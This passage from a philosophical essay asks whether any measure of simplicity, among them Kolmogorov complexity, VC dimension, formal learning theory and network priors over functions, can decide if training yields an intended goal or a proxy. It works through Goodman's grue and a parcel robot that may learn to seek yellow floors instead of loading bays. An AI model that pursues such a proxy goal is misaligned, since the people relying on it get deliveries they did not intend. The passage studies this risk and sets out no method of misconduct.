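One could reply that the choice of language makes little difference, because a fixed number of bits matters less as descriptions grow, and the goals of a capable AI system might take a great many bits to describe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point about grue but does not discuss goals.

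Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a learner that must choose a hypothesis about objects that each take *n* bits to specify. He asks how many bits a language needs to describe the hardest hypothesis in the learner's range, and how quickly this number grows with *n*. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" and "blue" might need ten times as many bits, because it has to replace each colour word with a roundabout phrase. But if the number grows in proportion to *n*² in one language, it does not grow like 2^*n* in the other. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect".

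In a language that allows definitions, the extra description length is even smaller, because a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and then use the new word. Aaronson compares this to a programming language that lacks multiplication and has only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would define multiplication in terms of F and then stop using F directly. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, no matter how often the programmer multiplies.

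Suppose a long description of a goal mentions the coin fifty times. In language A, where "coin" is a basic word, these mentions take 50 tokens. In language B, the croin language, "coin" is not a basic word, and the mentions take 200 tokens if the speaker writes "if training-type croin crall" each time. If B also has the word "define", the speaker can first write "define coin if training-type croin crall", which takes six tokens, and then use "coin" fifty times, for a total of 56.

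A rival goal has "croin" wherever this one has "coin". If language A also allows definitions, the coin version takes 50 tokens in A and the croin version takes 56. In language B, the croin version takes 50 and the coin version takes 56. With fifty thousand mentions, the lengths would be 50,000 and 50,006. The difference falls from 12% of the description to about 0.01%, but the coin version is still shorter in A and the croin version is still shorter in B, however long the descriptions get.

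Whether a relatively small difference in description length matters depends on how the learner responds to length. If each extra token halves the chance that training produces a goal, a six-token difference changes the odds by a factor of 64, whether the descriptions have fifty tokens or fifty thousand. If the learner responds only to differences that are large relative to the total length, the choice between languages A and B hardly matters here, but then neither language gives a strong reason to expect one goal over the other.

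Defining the missing word does not shorten the goals "get the coin" and "reach the croin". Each goal mentions its object once, so the definition takes more symbols than writing out the phrase. Aaronson accepts that the choice between green and grue could matter in small cases, such as when someone uses simplicity to predict the colour of emeralds. His result concerns the hardest hypothesis in a range that grows with *n*, whereas a pair of goals is a single case of fixed size.

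Aaronson identifies expressive power as one difference between languages that still matters at large *n*. One language might let a speaker nest expressions only two deep, while another has no such limit. Or one might have only "and", "or" and "not", while another also has "for every" and "there exists". A hypothesis that is short in the more powerful language can be exponentially longer in the weaker one. In Aaronson's example, someone who has never heard of differential equations would need a huge table of ready-made solutions to use Newton's mechanics. The table would seem no more elegant than the older astronomy of circles upon circles. He regards this as an objective gap in the person's mathematical abilities, unlike a difference in vocabulary.

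This could matter for goals. A language might be able to name positions on a screen but not to express "wherever the coin is". Describing the goal of getting the coin would then take a separate clause for each possible position, perhaps a hundred in all, while describing the goal of moving right would take one. A learner limited to this language would prefer moving right, and renaming the positions would not reverse that preference because the list of clauses would be just as long.

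Differences in expressive power cannot break the tie under Kolmogorov complexity, however, because it uses only universal languages. These can all simulate one another, so they are equally expressive. Expressive power could break the tie only if the learner's own language were weaker than a universal one, and anyone making this argument would have to show what that language's limits are.

Aaronson also does not claim to have solved Goodman's riddle. He thinks grue and the function F go "against the grain of the world", and that explaining why is more a problem about the world than about human concepts.

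### A guarantee that holds only in the long run

The physicist Markus Müller gives another answer to grue in *Law without law* (2019), which proposes a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will see next. He represents the observer's state as a string of bits that grows by one bit at each step, and a regularity as a test that a program can apply to the string. He proves that if the string has passed a test at each of the first *n* steps, and passing the test always leaves some way of passing it again, the probability that the string passes at the next step approaches 1 as *n* grows.

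Müller recognizes that the theorem seems to prove too much. Suppose one test checks whether the last bit of the string is 1. A second test, which is a version of grue, checks the same thing up to some very large length N, but after that it requires the last bit to be 0. An observer who has seen only 1s, and whose string is still shorter than N, has passed both tests every time. The theorem applies to both tests, yet they give conflicting predictions for what happens after N.

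Müller's solution is that the theorem describes only the long run. Both regularities become reliable if they continue for long enough, but the plain one does so much sooner. The proof puts an upper bound on the probability of exceptions to a regularity, summed over all steps, and the bound is lower when the test for that regularity has a shorter description. The grue-like test has to specify N, and Müller chooses an N that is hard to describe. He therefore expects an observer who has just reached length N to see another 1. The grue-like regularity would become reliable only well after N, and only if the observer had seen the bits change.

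This answer is right on an ordinary universal computer, but how hard something is to describe depends on the machine. Another machine could print N ones followed by endless zeros if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise run U on the remaining bits. Half of all random programs start with 0, so after N ones this machine assigns a probability of at least one half to the next bit being 0. The theorem holds for this machine too. If the next bit is 1, the special program is ruled out, and the machine then predicts much as U does.

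Müller accepts this consequence. He writes that one can give the next bit almost any probability between zero and one by choosing the machine. He therefore counts as predictions of his theory only those that are the same on every universal machine. One may choose any machine but must keep it when new bits arrive. He also connects the absence of a correct machine with Goodman's riddle. On this view, his theory makes no prediction about whether the bits change at N.

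The long-run guarantee helps even less with learned goals. It holds because evidence eventually corrects a predictor's bad initial preference. Training that rewards both goals equally provides no such evidence, so no amount of that training would change V's preference of about a trillion to one for the proxy.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious objection to V is that it is rigged. It is an ordinary computer with the proxy goal added by hand, and nobody would choose it without wanting that result. If such machines could be excluded on principle, the description lengths on the remaining machines might be similar enough to rank most pairs of goals the same way.

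Requiring the machine to be simple does not settle the choice, because a machine's simplicity is the length of its description on some other machine, which must also be chosen. Müller looked for a criterion that avoids this regress, based on the idea that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. For example, V can imitate U after reading a single bit, while U needs a long interpreter to imitate V. This difficulty could identify unnatural machines without anyone having to choose a standard first.

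He turned the idea into a random walk between computers. After a computer has read one bit, it will process the remaining bits in some definite way, so it has in effect become another computer. V becomes U when it reads a 1. When V reads a 0, it can only print the proxy goal, so it is no longer universal. The walk starts at a universal computer and moves one bit at a time. If both 0 and 1 lead to a universal computer, a coin toss chooses the bit, and if only one does, the walk follows that one. The walk moves from V to U in one step, but it gets from U to V only if the coin tosses happen to spell out an interpreter for V.

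If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights. Machines like V would have tiny weights. One could then use the weights to average a string's probability over all universal computers and obtain a measure that did not depend on choosing one of them.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mₙ reads n bits. If all the bits are 0, the machine behaves like U from then on, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is one half at M₁, one quarter at M₂ and one eighth at M₃, and it shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has a probability of about 0.29 of staying in the series forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly altered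 copies of itself.

Some smaller collections of machines do have stable long-run shares. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection switches to imitating one particular computer whenever a certain string, such as 0110, appears in its input. But someone has to choose the string and the computer, and the weights depend on that choice.

Müller gives a more general reason why the search fails. If any collection of machines has stable shares, applying the same one-to-one relabelling to everything they print produces another collection with stable shares, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original. He illustrates this with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's exact state, a physicist first has to write the state as a string, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Switching formats amounts to renaming the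 states, and it can change how complex each one is.

A relabelled machine, W, matches grue better than V does. W runs every program as U does, except that it prints the proxy goal whenever U would print the intended goal, and vice versa. On W, the proxy goal has a complexity of 40 bits and the intended goal has 60.

W is no harder to imitate than U. Suppose a prefix *x* makes U imitate W by running a program and then swapping the two goals if either appears. Given the same prefix, W carries out the same steps and then swaps the result again, as it does with all its output. The two swaps cancel, so W behaves exactly like U. Because one prefix works in both directions, the asymmetry that counted against V is absent here. This case also fails the check that Neth proposed for grue. A person who grew up programming W could object that U is really W with two goals exchanged, and could support the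 objection with exactly the same interpreter.

To avoid choosing arbitrarily between U and W, one might use a collection that contains the swapped version of every machine in it. Müller proves that if such a collection has stable shares, a string and its relabelled counterpart receive the same probability, so the intended goal and the proxy goal would tie. If the collection includes every possible relabelling, infinitely many strings must have equal probability, which is impossible unless all the probabilities are zero. Müller uses this as a second proof that the set of all universal computers has no stable shares.

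Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will run into the same ambiguity of names. His theorems prove this for the kind of random walk he studies. His argument for the broader conclusion assumes that no way of writing things as strings is better justified than its relabellings. Someone who thinks the world itself favours some descriptions would reject this assumption, but would then be relying on a fact from outside the theory of computation.

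A more modest approach is to compare goals only within a family of languages. Suppose that a family includes U, and that the description lengths of any string in two of its languages differ by at most 8 bits. The intended goal is 20 bits shorter than the proxy goal in U, and switching languages within the family can change that gap by at most 16 bits, so the intended goal is simpler in every language in the family. But the proxy goal is 40 bits shorter in V, so it would be simpler in every language of an equally close family around V. Agreement within a family therefore counts only if there is a reason to prefer that family, such as evidence that its languages resemble the way a particular system learns.

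### Simplicity realism

People who compare goals by simplicity seldom specify a programming language. Carlsmith discusses a measure that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses in arguments about which goals training will produce. The measure is how long a trained network's procedure would be if it were rewritten as a program in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language, for the same reasons that Kolmogorov complexity does. Carlsmith says it is unclear to him when the translation constants would matter to such an analysis.

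He suspects that many of these discussions tacitly assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is objective and does not ultimately depend on anyone's choice of language or machine, and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. A realist could say that the intended goal in the example really is simpler than the proxy, and that V measures simplicity badly.

Carlsmith allows that this may have some merit. He has the impression that different measures of complexity often agree, as we would expect if they all measured the same thing. But he adds that their agreement could have many explanations. One is that people designed the languages. Programmers generally want to add numbers, repeat steps and store lists, so their languages make these operations short to write, and interpreters between them need not be very long. Two such languages could rank most goals similarly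 because their designers had similar needs. So we cannot tell from the agreement alone whether a learner with a quite different history would rank goals the same way.

The realist also has to explain what makes U right and W wrong. Neither the invariance theorem nor the length of the program one machine needs to imitate another distinguishes them. Even if some further fact made the intended goal objectively simpler, that would not show that training favours it. A network might still learn in a way that made the proxy goal easier to reach, just as V is a perfectly good computer on which a shorter program prints the proxy goal.

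One can avoid the problem by calling a goal simpler if training is more likely to produce it. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. He gives the example of a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it. Training then favours simple goals by definition, just as any learner favours the simpler hypothesis by its own measure.

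Carlsmith neither assumes nor rejects simplicity realism. He writes that without an objective sense of simplicity, it becomes more important to say which sense one means. He therefore often prefers to count the parameters a network uses to carry out a procedure, which avoids having to choose a language in which to rewrite the procedure.

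## Whether any measure of complexity is independent of representation

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a programming language, and the invariance theorem does not remove that dependence when we compare two particular goals. A short argument suggests that no measure can rank two goals without depending on how we describe them. The argument assumes only that we can write a goal as a rule.

### The relabelling argument

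A goal sorts outcomes into those that achieve it and those that do not, so we can treat it as a rule that answers yes or no for each possible outcome. For the parcel robot, suppose there are only four kinds of delivery:

| Delivery to | Intended goal (loading bay) | Proxy goal (yellow floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow loading bay | yes | yes |
| Grey loading bay | yes | no |
| Yellow canteen | no | yes |
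| Grey canteen | no | no |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A representation-free measure of complexity gives the same value to any two rules that a relabelling carries into each other.
2. For any two yes/no rules, some relabelling carries one into the other. It switches the answer at exactly the inputs where the rules disagree.
3. So a representation-free measure gives every yes/no rule the same value, and ranks nothing.

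Premise 2 holds because there are only two answers. Where two rules disagree, the opposite of one rule's answer has to be the other rule's answer. The robot's two goals disagree about the grey loading bay and the yellow canteen. If we switch the intended goal's answers there, "yes, yes, no, no" becomes "yes, no, yes, no", which is the proxy goal, and the same switch turns the proxy goal back into the intended one. Goodman did this to green. His two answers are "green" and "blue", and he switched them for the stones that no one examines before *t*. (The restriction to two answers is not essential. If a rule assigns one of many rewards to each input, we can exchange the two rules' rewards at each input and leave all other rewards alone.)

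Since premise 2 is a matter of logic, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1. One way is to assign numbers directly to the goals, such as 1 to delivering to the loading bay and 2 to delivering to yellow floor. This measure is independent of vocabulary in the sense that the numbers would stay the same if we spoke another language. It violates premise 1 because it gives different values to two rules that a relabelling exchanges. The measure is coherent, but whoever assigned the numbers chose which goal counts as simpler, and would need a reason for not assigning them the other way round.

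A more promising way is to allow only some relabellings. If we may shuffle the inputs but not switch the answers, the number of inputs that get a yes stays the same, so we could call a goal simpler if fewer outcomes achieve it. This ranks some goals, but not the robot's two, because each has two yeses. Swapping the grey bay with the yellow canteen turns one goal into the other, so any measure unaffected by shuffling must give them the same value. If instead the only relabelling allowed swaps yes and no everywhere, a measure must give the intended goal the same value as its opposite, but it may put the intended goal above or below the proxy.

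A measure of complexity that is independent of representation must give equal complexity only to rules that an allowed relabelling turns into one another. Allowing fewer relabellings therefore lets a measure distinguish more rules by complexity, but it does not by itself determine the ranking, because several different measures may still qualify. Anyone who restricts the relabellings must say which ones are allowed and why, and a good answer would probably have to depend on facts about the world rather than on the form of the rules.

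The robot's two goals lead to different deliveries when the loading bay is grey, so they are not one goal in two notations. If they were, there would be nothing to rank. Norton's suspicion that the green and grue descriptions might be two notations for the same facts therefore does not help here.

### Indifference in two vocabularies at once

People who use simplicity to make predictions usually give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, meaning their probability before any evidence comes in. If premise 1 applies to priors, every rule must have the same prior probability. The robot's four deliveries allow 16 yes/no rules, so each would get 1/16. Suppose we then learn that the yellow bay gets a yes and the grey canteen a no. Four of the 16 rules agree with this, and two of those four answer yes for the grey bay, so the probability of a yes there is still one half.

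Under a uniform prior, observations don't change predictions about unseen cases, however many observations there are. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) explains that someone with a uniform prior who has seen 99 green emeralds still gives the hundredth a probability of one half of being green. Neth identifies this fact, which George Boole noticed in the nineteenth century, as the key idea behind the No Free Lunch theorem in machine learning, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under a uniform prior.

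A weaker demand leaves room for learning. A prior is exchangeable if the probability of a sequence of emeralds depends only on how many are green and how many are blue, and not on their order. One natural exchangeable prior gives equal probability to each possible number of green emeralds and divides it equally among the orders. With three emeralds there are four possible numbers, so three greens (GGG) gets 1/4. The three sequences with two greens and one blue share another 1/4, so each gets 1/12. After two greens, the probability that the third emerald is green is

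(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

A speaker of the grue language can apply the same recipe to the number of grue emeralds. Let *t* fall between the second and third observations. The first two emeralds are then grue if green, and the third is grue if blue. "All grue" is the sequence GGB, which gets probability 1/4, while GGG gets 1/12, so the probability of a third green emerald after two greens is 1/4. Neth works out the same conflict for two emeralds, where the two languages give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

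Perhaps a forecaster could avoid favoring either vocabulary by being indifferent to order in both. The following table lists what is needed to work out what that implies.

| Colours in order | Number blue | Number bleen |
|---|---|---|
| GGG | 0 | 1 |
| GGB | 1 | 0 |
| GBG | 1 | 2 |
| BGG | 1 | 2 |
| GBB | 2 | 1 |
| BGB | 2 | 1 |
| BBG | 2 | 3 |
| BBB | 3 | 2 |

If the prior is exchangeable in green and blue, sequences with the same number of blue emeralds have the same probability:

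P(GGB) = P(GBG) = P(BGG) and P(GBB) = P(BGB) = P(BBG).

If it is also exchangeable in grue and bleen, sequences with the same number of bleen emeralds have the same probability:

P(GGG) = P(GBB) = P(BGB) and P(GBG) = P(BGG) = P(BBB).

GBB appears in both lines, so GGG, GBB, BGB and BBG all have the same probability, *a*. GBG also appears in both lines, so GGB, GBG, BGG and BBB all have the same probability, *b*. Sequences in the first group have zero or two blue emeralds, and those in the second have one or three, so a sequence's probability depends only on whether its number of blue emeralds is even or odd.

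Since the eight probabilities sum to 1, *a* + *b* = 1/4. The forecasts for the third emerald are

P(third green | two greens) = P(GGG) / (P(GGG) + P(GGB)) = a / (a + b) = 4a,

P(third green | two blues) = P(BBG) / (P(BBG) + P(BBB)) = a / (a + b) = 4a.

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, the forecaster gives the third emerald an 80% chance of being green after either two greens or two blues, and a 20% chance after one of each. This is not what we ordinarily mean by learning about the colour of emeralds from experience.

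Even this sensitivity disappears if there is a fourth emerald. Suppose the forecaster is indifferent to order in both vocabularies for four emeralds, with *t* in the same place. The same reasoning gives one probability, *a′*, to each of the eight sequences with an even number of blues and another, *b′*, to each of the eight with an odd number, so *a′* + *b′* = 1/8. Any sequence of three emeralds can be extended to one even sequence and one odd sequence, so it has a probability of 1/8, and the forecast for the third emerald is always one half. A forecaster who is completely neutral between the two vocabularies is therefore back to the uniform prior, at least for every emerald but the last.

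So a forecaster who wants to learn has to give up one of the two kinds of exchangeability. Neth offers a reason to give up exchangeability in grue and bleen. A prior that is certain the first emerald will be green and the second blue is exchangeable in those terms, since it makes both emeralds certain to be grue. But if we draw at random from a box with one green and one blue emerald, either can come first. Anyone who believes that emeralds arrive at random, and that their colours do not depend on when we look, has a reason to reject that prior in any language. Neth also gives the subjectivist reply that the two kinds of exchangeability express different judgements about how to reason, and that nothing objective decides between them.

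The argument from random drawing seems to me stronger than this reply for actual emeralds, but it doesn't apply well to the parcel robot. The designers used only warehouses with yellow bays, not a random sample of all the buildings the robot will ever work in. The assumption that would justify ignoring order therefore fails in exactly the cases where the two goals would lead the robot to act differently.

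### Titelbaum's theorem

Exchangeability is only one way of being neutral. A more general result comes from Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*. He points out that Goodman examined only a few theories of evidence, and that Goodman's conclusion was much broader than his examples supported. Titelbaum considers any relation of the form "evidence *e* favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂", whether or not it involves probabilities. He assumes that evidence never favours each of two hypotheses over the other, and asks whether such a relation can have two further properties:

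- **Substantivity.** In at least one case, *e* favours h₁ over h₂ although the three are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them can be true and the rest false.
- **Identical treatment of predicate permutations.** If *e* favours h₁ over h₂, this remains so when we exchange predicates throughout all three sentences.

The theorem is that no relation has both properties. It concerns languages with finitely many names and one-place predicates such as "is green", joined by "and", "or" and "not", and it has three technical conditions. First, the language must be rich enough to express whatever structure the evidence depends on. Second, its complete descriptions, which specify which predicates apply to each named object, must each be possible, and together they must cover all the possibilities without overlapping. Third, there must always be another property that is logically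 independent of those already in the language. Titelbaum's example is whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in its first decimal place, then in its second, and so on.

The proof assumes that *e* favours h₁ over h₂. It then constructs a new language in which swapping two predicates, F and G, turns h₁ into h₂ and h₂ into h₁ but leaves the meaning of *e* unchanged. By identical treatment, *e* must also favour h₂ over h₁, which is a contradiction.

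To build the language, Titelbaum sorts the complete descriptions by which of the three sentences they make true. He needs equal numbers that make only h₁ true and only h₂ true, and equal numbers that make just *e* and h₁ true and just *e* and h₂ true. If one description makes only h₁ true and three make only h₂ true, he can split the one into three by bringing in independent properties, such as those decimal places, and treat each part as a complete description in the new language. He then pairs the descriptions across these matched groups. One member of each pair becomes "F and not G", the other becomes "G and not F", and the two agree on all the other predicates. Exchanging F and G therefore exchanges the members of each pair.

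The splitting step also shows why counting possibilities cannot measure simplicity without a choice of language. A hypothesis that covers one possibility in the first language covers three in the second, although its meaning is the same.

The emerald hypotheses are not independent of the evidence or of each other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined before *t* are green, and they cannot both be true if some emerald goes unexamined until later. In an appendix, Titelbaum relaxes the conditions to allow cases like this. He requires that the hypotheses and the evidence could all be false together, and that neither hypothesis is strictly stronger than the other, whether we assume the evidence is true or false. The emerald hypotheses meet these conditions.

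Suppose someone uses simplicity to choose between two goals that fit the training equally well. The choice goes beyond what the training data logically imply, so it is a case of substantive favouring, and the theorem applies. The person must therefore be treating some properties differently from others. Titelbaum stresses that such favouritism comes before the evidence, which here means before any training data.

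Goodman thought that rules of induction and accepted inferences could justify each other through mutual adjustment. Titelbaum also considers this approach, including any procedure that starts with a list of special properties and a proposed favouring relation and adjusts them until they match. If the correct relation is substantive and the procedure treats all properties alike at the outset, it cannot reach that relation from every starting point.

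He argues that which properties deserve special treatment is an empirical question, but that evidence cannot answer it unless we already know which properties to favour. He therefore recommends giving up the idea of an objective relation between evidence and hypotheses alone, and accepting that what evidence supports depends partly on features of the person who has it. This is a considerable concession about what people ought to believe, but a much smaller one about training, because researchers can study which properties a network favours without first deciding which ones it should favour.

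### VC dimension and the PAC bound

One well-known measure of complexity, the VC dimension, does satisfy premise 1. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who devised it, and it applies to a class of rules. The class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to each input, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

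The class of rules for the parcel robot that depend only on the kind of room has four members: always yes, always no, yes only for loading bays, and yes only for canteens. It shatters the pair of the yellow bay and the yellow canteen, because the four rules give all four combinations of answers. Shattering three inputs would take eight rules, so the VC dimension of the class is 2.

Suppose we switch the answers that every rule in a class gives on some fixed set of inputs. If the old class could produce every combination of answers on a given set of inputs, so can the new one, because we can get any combination by switching the old rule that gave the opposite answers at the fixed inputs and the same answers elsewhere. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the VC dimension either. It is therefore the same in every vocabulary, including those of green and grue.

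It helps determine how many examples a learner needs. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives inputs drawn at random from a fixed source, with the correct answer for each, and picks any rule in its class that fits all these examples. A rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new input from the same source. The aim is for the error to be at most ε, except with a small probability δ that the sample is unrepresentative.

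Suppose the class contains N rules, one of which is correct. A rule with an error above ε fits a random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any of the bad rules fits all the examples is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, a class of two rules needs 106 examples and a class of a million needs 369. If the class is infinite but has a finite VC dimension *d*, a similar bound holds, with a multiple of *d*·ln(1/ε) in place of ln N.

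Aaronson discusses PAC learning in connection with Hume's problem of induction, and the bound partly answers that problem by giving conditions under which past success makes future success likely. But it doesn't help us choose between two particular goals. A class with a single member has a VC dimension of 0, because shattering even one input takes two rules, one that answers yes and one that answers no. The class containing only the intended goal and the class containing only the proxy therefore both have dimension 0. The measure is independent of vocabulary, but it gives every individual rule the same value, as the relabelling argument implies it must.

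The sample bound does not separate the goals either, because it concerns only new inputs from the source that supplied the examples. If grey bays and yellow canteens make up more than 5% of that source, 106 examples will rule out the wrong goal with a probability of at least 99%. If they never occur there, both goals have zero error, and a learner that picks the proxy meets the PAC standard.

One could try to assign a dimension to a single goal by arranging classes in a nested sequence and giving each goal the dimension of the smallest class that contains it. Suppose the sequence starts with the four rules that depend only on the kind of room and continues with all 16 rules. The intended goal gets 2 and the proxy gets 4, since the class of all rules shatters all four inputs. If the sequence instead starts with the four rules that depend only on floor colour, the proxy gets 2 and the intended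 goal gets 4. Swapping the grey bay with the yellow canteen turns one sequence into the other and leaves every dimension unchanged. The dimensions of the classes do not depend on vocabulary, but the ranking of the goals depends on which feature we put first in the sequence.

### Counting changes of mind

Formal learning theory, the study of which methods of inquiry lead to true conclusions and how efficiently they do so, offers an argument for green that holds in any vocabulary. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, applies the theory to a version of the riddle with infinitely many hypotheses. Either all emeralds are green, or they are grue(*t*) for some whole number *t*, meaning that those examined before the *t*-th are green and the rest are blue. The inquirer examines the emeralds one at a time.

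A method tells the inquirer what to conjecture after each observation. It is reliable if an inquirer who follows it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever that is. A reliable method can still behave strangely for any length of time, so Schulte adds two requirements. The inquirer should reach the truth as fast as possible, meaning that no other reliable method is at least as fast in every case and faster in some. She should also minimize the number of times she abandons a conjecture in the worst case.

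Suppose she conjectures green until she sees a blue emerald. If all emeralds are green, she never changes her mind. If the *t*-th is blue, she switches to grue(*t*), which must then be true, so she changes her mind once. Suppose instead that after one green emerald she conjectures grue(3). If the second and third emeralds are green, this conjecture is false, and if green emeralds keep coming she must eventually conjecture green or risk being wrong forever. If a blue emerald appears after that, she has to change her mind a second time. Schulte proves, in a result he credits jointly to Kevin Kelly, that conjecturing green until a blue emerald appears is the only method that meets all the requirements.

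The result does not depend on vocabulary, because it uses only facts about which observations rule out which hypotheses, and translation does not change those facts. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) formally proves this for all problems of this kind. A speaker of the grue language would translate the favoured conjecture as "grue(*t*) until *t* and bleen(*t*) afterwards" and have the same reason to adopt it.

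Green wins because it has a special place in the set of hypotheses. No finite number of green emeralds establishes that all are green, but a run of green emeralds followed by a blue one establishes a particular grue hypothesis. Switching the colours from the third emerald onwards exchanges green with grue(3), but it does not map the set of hypotheses to itself, because it turns grue(5) into "two greens, two blues, then green forever", which is not in the set.

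The philosopher David Chart objected that a different set of hypotheses favours grue. His example uses predicates that Schulte calls "gruegr", for things that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, and green from then on. A small version shows how this works:

| Hypothesis | Colours of the emeralds, in order |
|---|---|
| All green | G G G G G G … |
| Grue(3) | G G B B B B … |
| Green again from the fourth | G G B G G G … |
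| Green again from the fifth | G G B B G G … |
| and so on | |

Suppose an inquirer has seen two green emeralds. If she conjectures green and the third is blue, she has to change her mind. If blue emeralds keep coming, she must eventually conjecture grue(3), and a later green one may force a second change. If she conjectures grue(3) instead, she changes her mind at most once, because any later green emerald establishes one of the other hypotheses. The recommended conjecture after two green emeralds is therefore that emeralds are grue.

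Schulte's *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* calls Chart's construction rigorous and correct. Schulte replies that his theory concerns which hypothesis to choose given the evidence and a set of alternatives, not a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence alone. The theory does not settle which alternatives to take seriously. He chose his set because those were the hypotheses Goodman wrote about, and he takes Chart's example as proof that the method has no bias towards green. Schulte and Chart both seem to be right. The account is neutral between vocabularies, so it gives an inquirer no reason to leave out the gruegr hypotheses.

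The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a measure that uses this idea to rank individual hypotheses. We start with a set of hypotheses and give rank 0 to each one that some finite run of observations could establish by ruling out all the others. We remove these, give rank 1 to those that observations could then establish among the remainder, and so on. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. In Schulte's set, every grue hypothesis has rank 0 and green has rank 1. In the small version of Chart's set, green and all the gruegr hypotheses have rank 0 and grue(3) has rank 1. Green and grue(3) therefore swap ranks between the two sets, although the language is the same.

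If the set contains only green and grue(3), both have rank 0, because the third emerald will show which is true. This is again the tie that the relabelling argument predicts for two rules by themselves. Green is simpler than grue(3) only if the set also contains suitable other hypotheses.

The argument for green also depends on counting every change of mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly have proposed counting only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one, which are arguably worse. An inquirer can conjecture one grue hypothesis after another while green emeralds keep coming, and until she reaches the truth, each change replaces one false hypothesis with another. If she never gives up the green hypothesis while it still fits the observations, she never changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. By this count, Schulte's version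 of the riddle gives no reason to start with green.

Schulte's theory also measures difficulty, but for whole inquiries. Finding out whether a particular kind of particle exists takes at most one change of mind, as the emerald problem does, and finding out whether there are exactly *n* kinds takes at most two. To apply this theory to the parcel robot, we would have to treat the rewards as observations and the two goals as hypotheses about them. Schulte identifies a hypothesis with the set of observation sequences on which it is correct. If every warehouse in training has a yellow bay and no other yellow room, the intended goal and the proxy predict the same rewards throughout training. By his definition they are then a single hypothesis, so there are no changes of mind to count.

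## Complexity relative to a network's architecture

A measure of complexity has to treat some properties as special. A trained network may determine which ones, because its architecture, initial weights and training rule do not depend on anyone's vocabulary. So perhaps the relevant language is the network's own, and one goal is simpler than another for a given network if that network needs less of some resource to carry it out. This proposal is incomplete until someone specifies the resource.

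### Three senses of simplicity

Carlsmith separates three things people mean when they call what a network has learned simple. Re-writing simplicity depends on how short the network's procedure is when rewritten as code. Parameter simplicity depends on how few parameters the network uses to encode the procedure. Trivial simplicity just means higher prior probability.

Re-writing simplicity depends on a programming language, and it also assumes that one can describe the network's procedure more abstractly than by listing all its parameters. Carlsmith thinks it's an interesting question how well arguments from simplicity would hold up without this assumption.

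Training may favour parameter simplicity because a network has a limited number of parameters. A network that uses fewer of them for its main procedure has more left for other things that raise its reward. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling account of why simplicity would matter, though he leaves open how to count the parameters that a procedure uses.

Trivial simplicity is easy to confuse with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Occam's razor is a substantive claim only if it uses an independent notion of simplicity, and trivial simplicity is not one.

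Once we know what a network receives as input, we can use parameter simplicity to compare green with grue. Suppose one input is +1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, and another is +1 if someone examines the stone before *t* and −1 if not. To report whether the stone is green, the network only has to pass on the colour input, which takes one parameter. Whether the stone is grue depends on the product of the two inputs, and no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four cases. The network therefore needs an extra layer of units, and one solution uses seven nonzero parameters.

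If the colour input is instead +1 for grue and −1 for bleen, grue takes one parameter and green takes seven, because a stone is green exactly when the product of the new inputs is +1. The two machines are symmetric in the same way as the two vocabularies. A network connected to an ordinary camera is like the original machine, and a network connected to Tamara's sensor, which lights up for grue things, is like the new one.

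### The probability of a function under random parameters

Another way to find out which functions a network is biased towards is to set its parameters at random and see which function it computes. Different parameter settings can compute the same function, so some functions come up more often than others. The probability P(f) that random parameters compute the function *f* is called the network's prior over functions.

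The parcel robot gives a small example. Let *b* be +1 for a loading bay and −1 for a canteen, and let *y* be +1 for a yellow floor and −1 for a grey one. The network says yes to a delivery if

w₁b + w₂y > 0,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Its answers depend only on which weight is larger in size and on that weight's sign. Four rules are therefore possible, each with probability 1/4: the intended goal, the proxy goal and their opposites. Training requires a yes for the yellow bay and a no for the grey canteen, which excludes the opposites. The intended goal and the proxy goal then have a probability of one half each.

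Suppose the colour sensor sends a stronger signal, so that *y* is +3 or −3. The robot now has the intended goal only if the absolute value of w₁ is more than three times that of w₂. This has probability (2/π)·arctan(1/3), or about 20%, so the proxy goal has a probability of about 80%. Tripling the signal only changes the units in a description of the floor, but it changes what this network is likely to compute.

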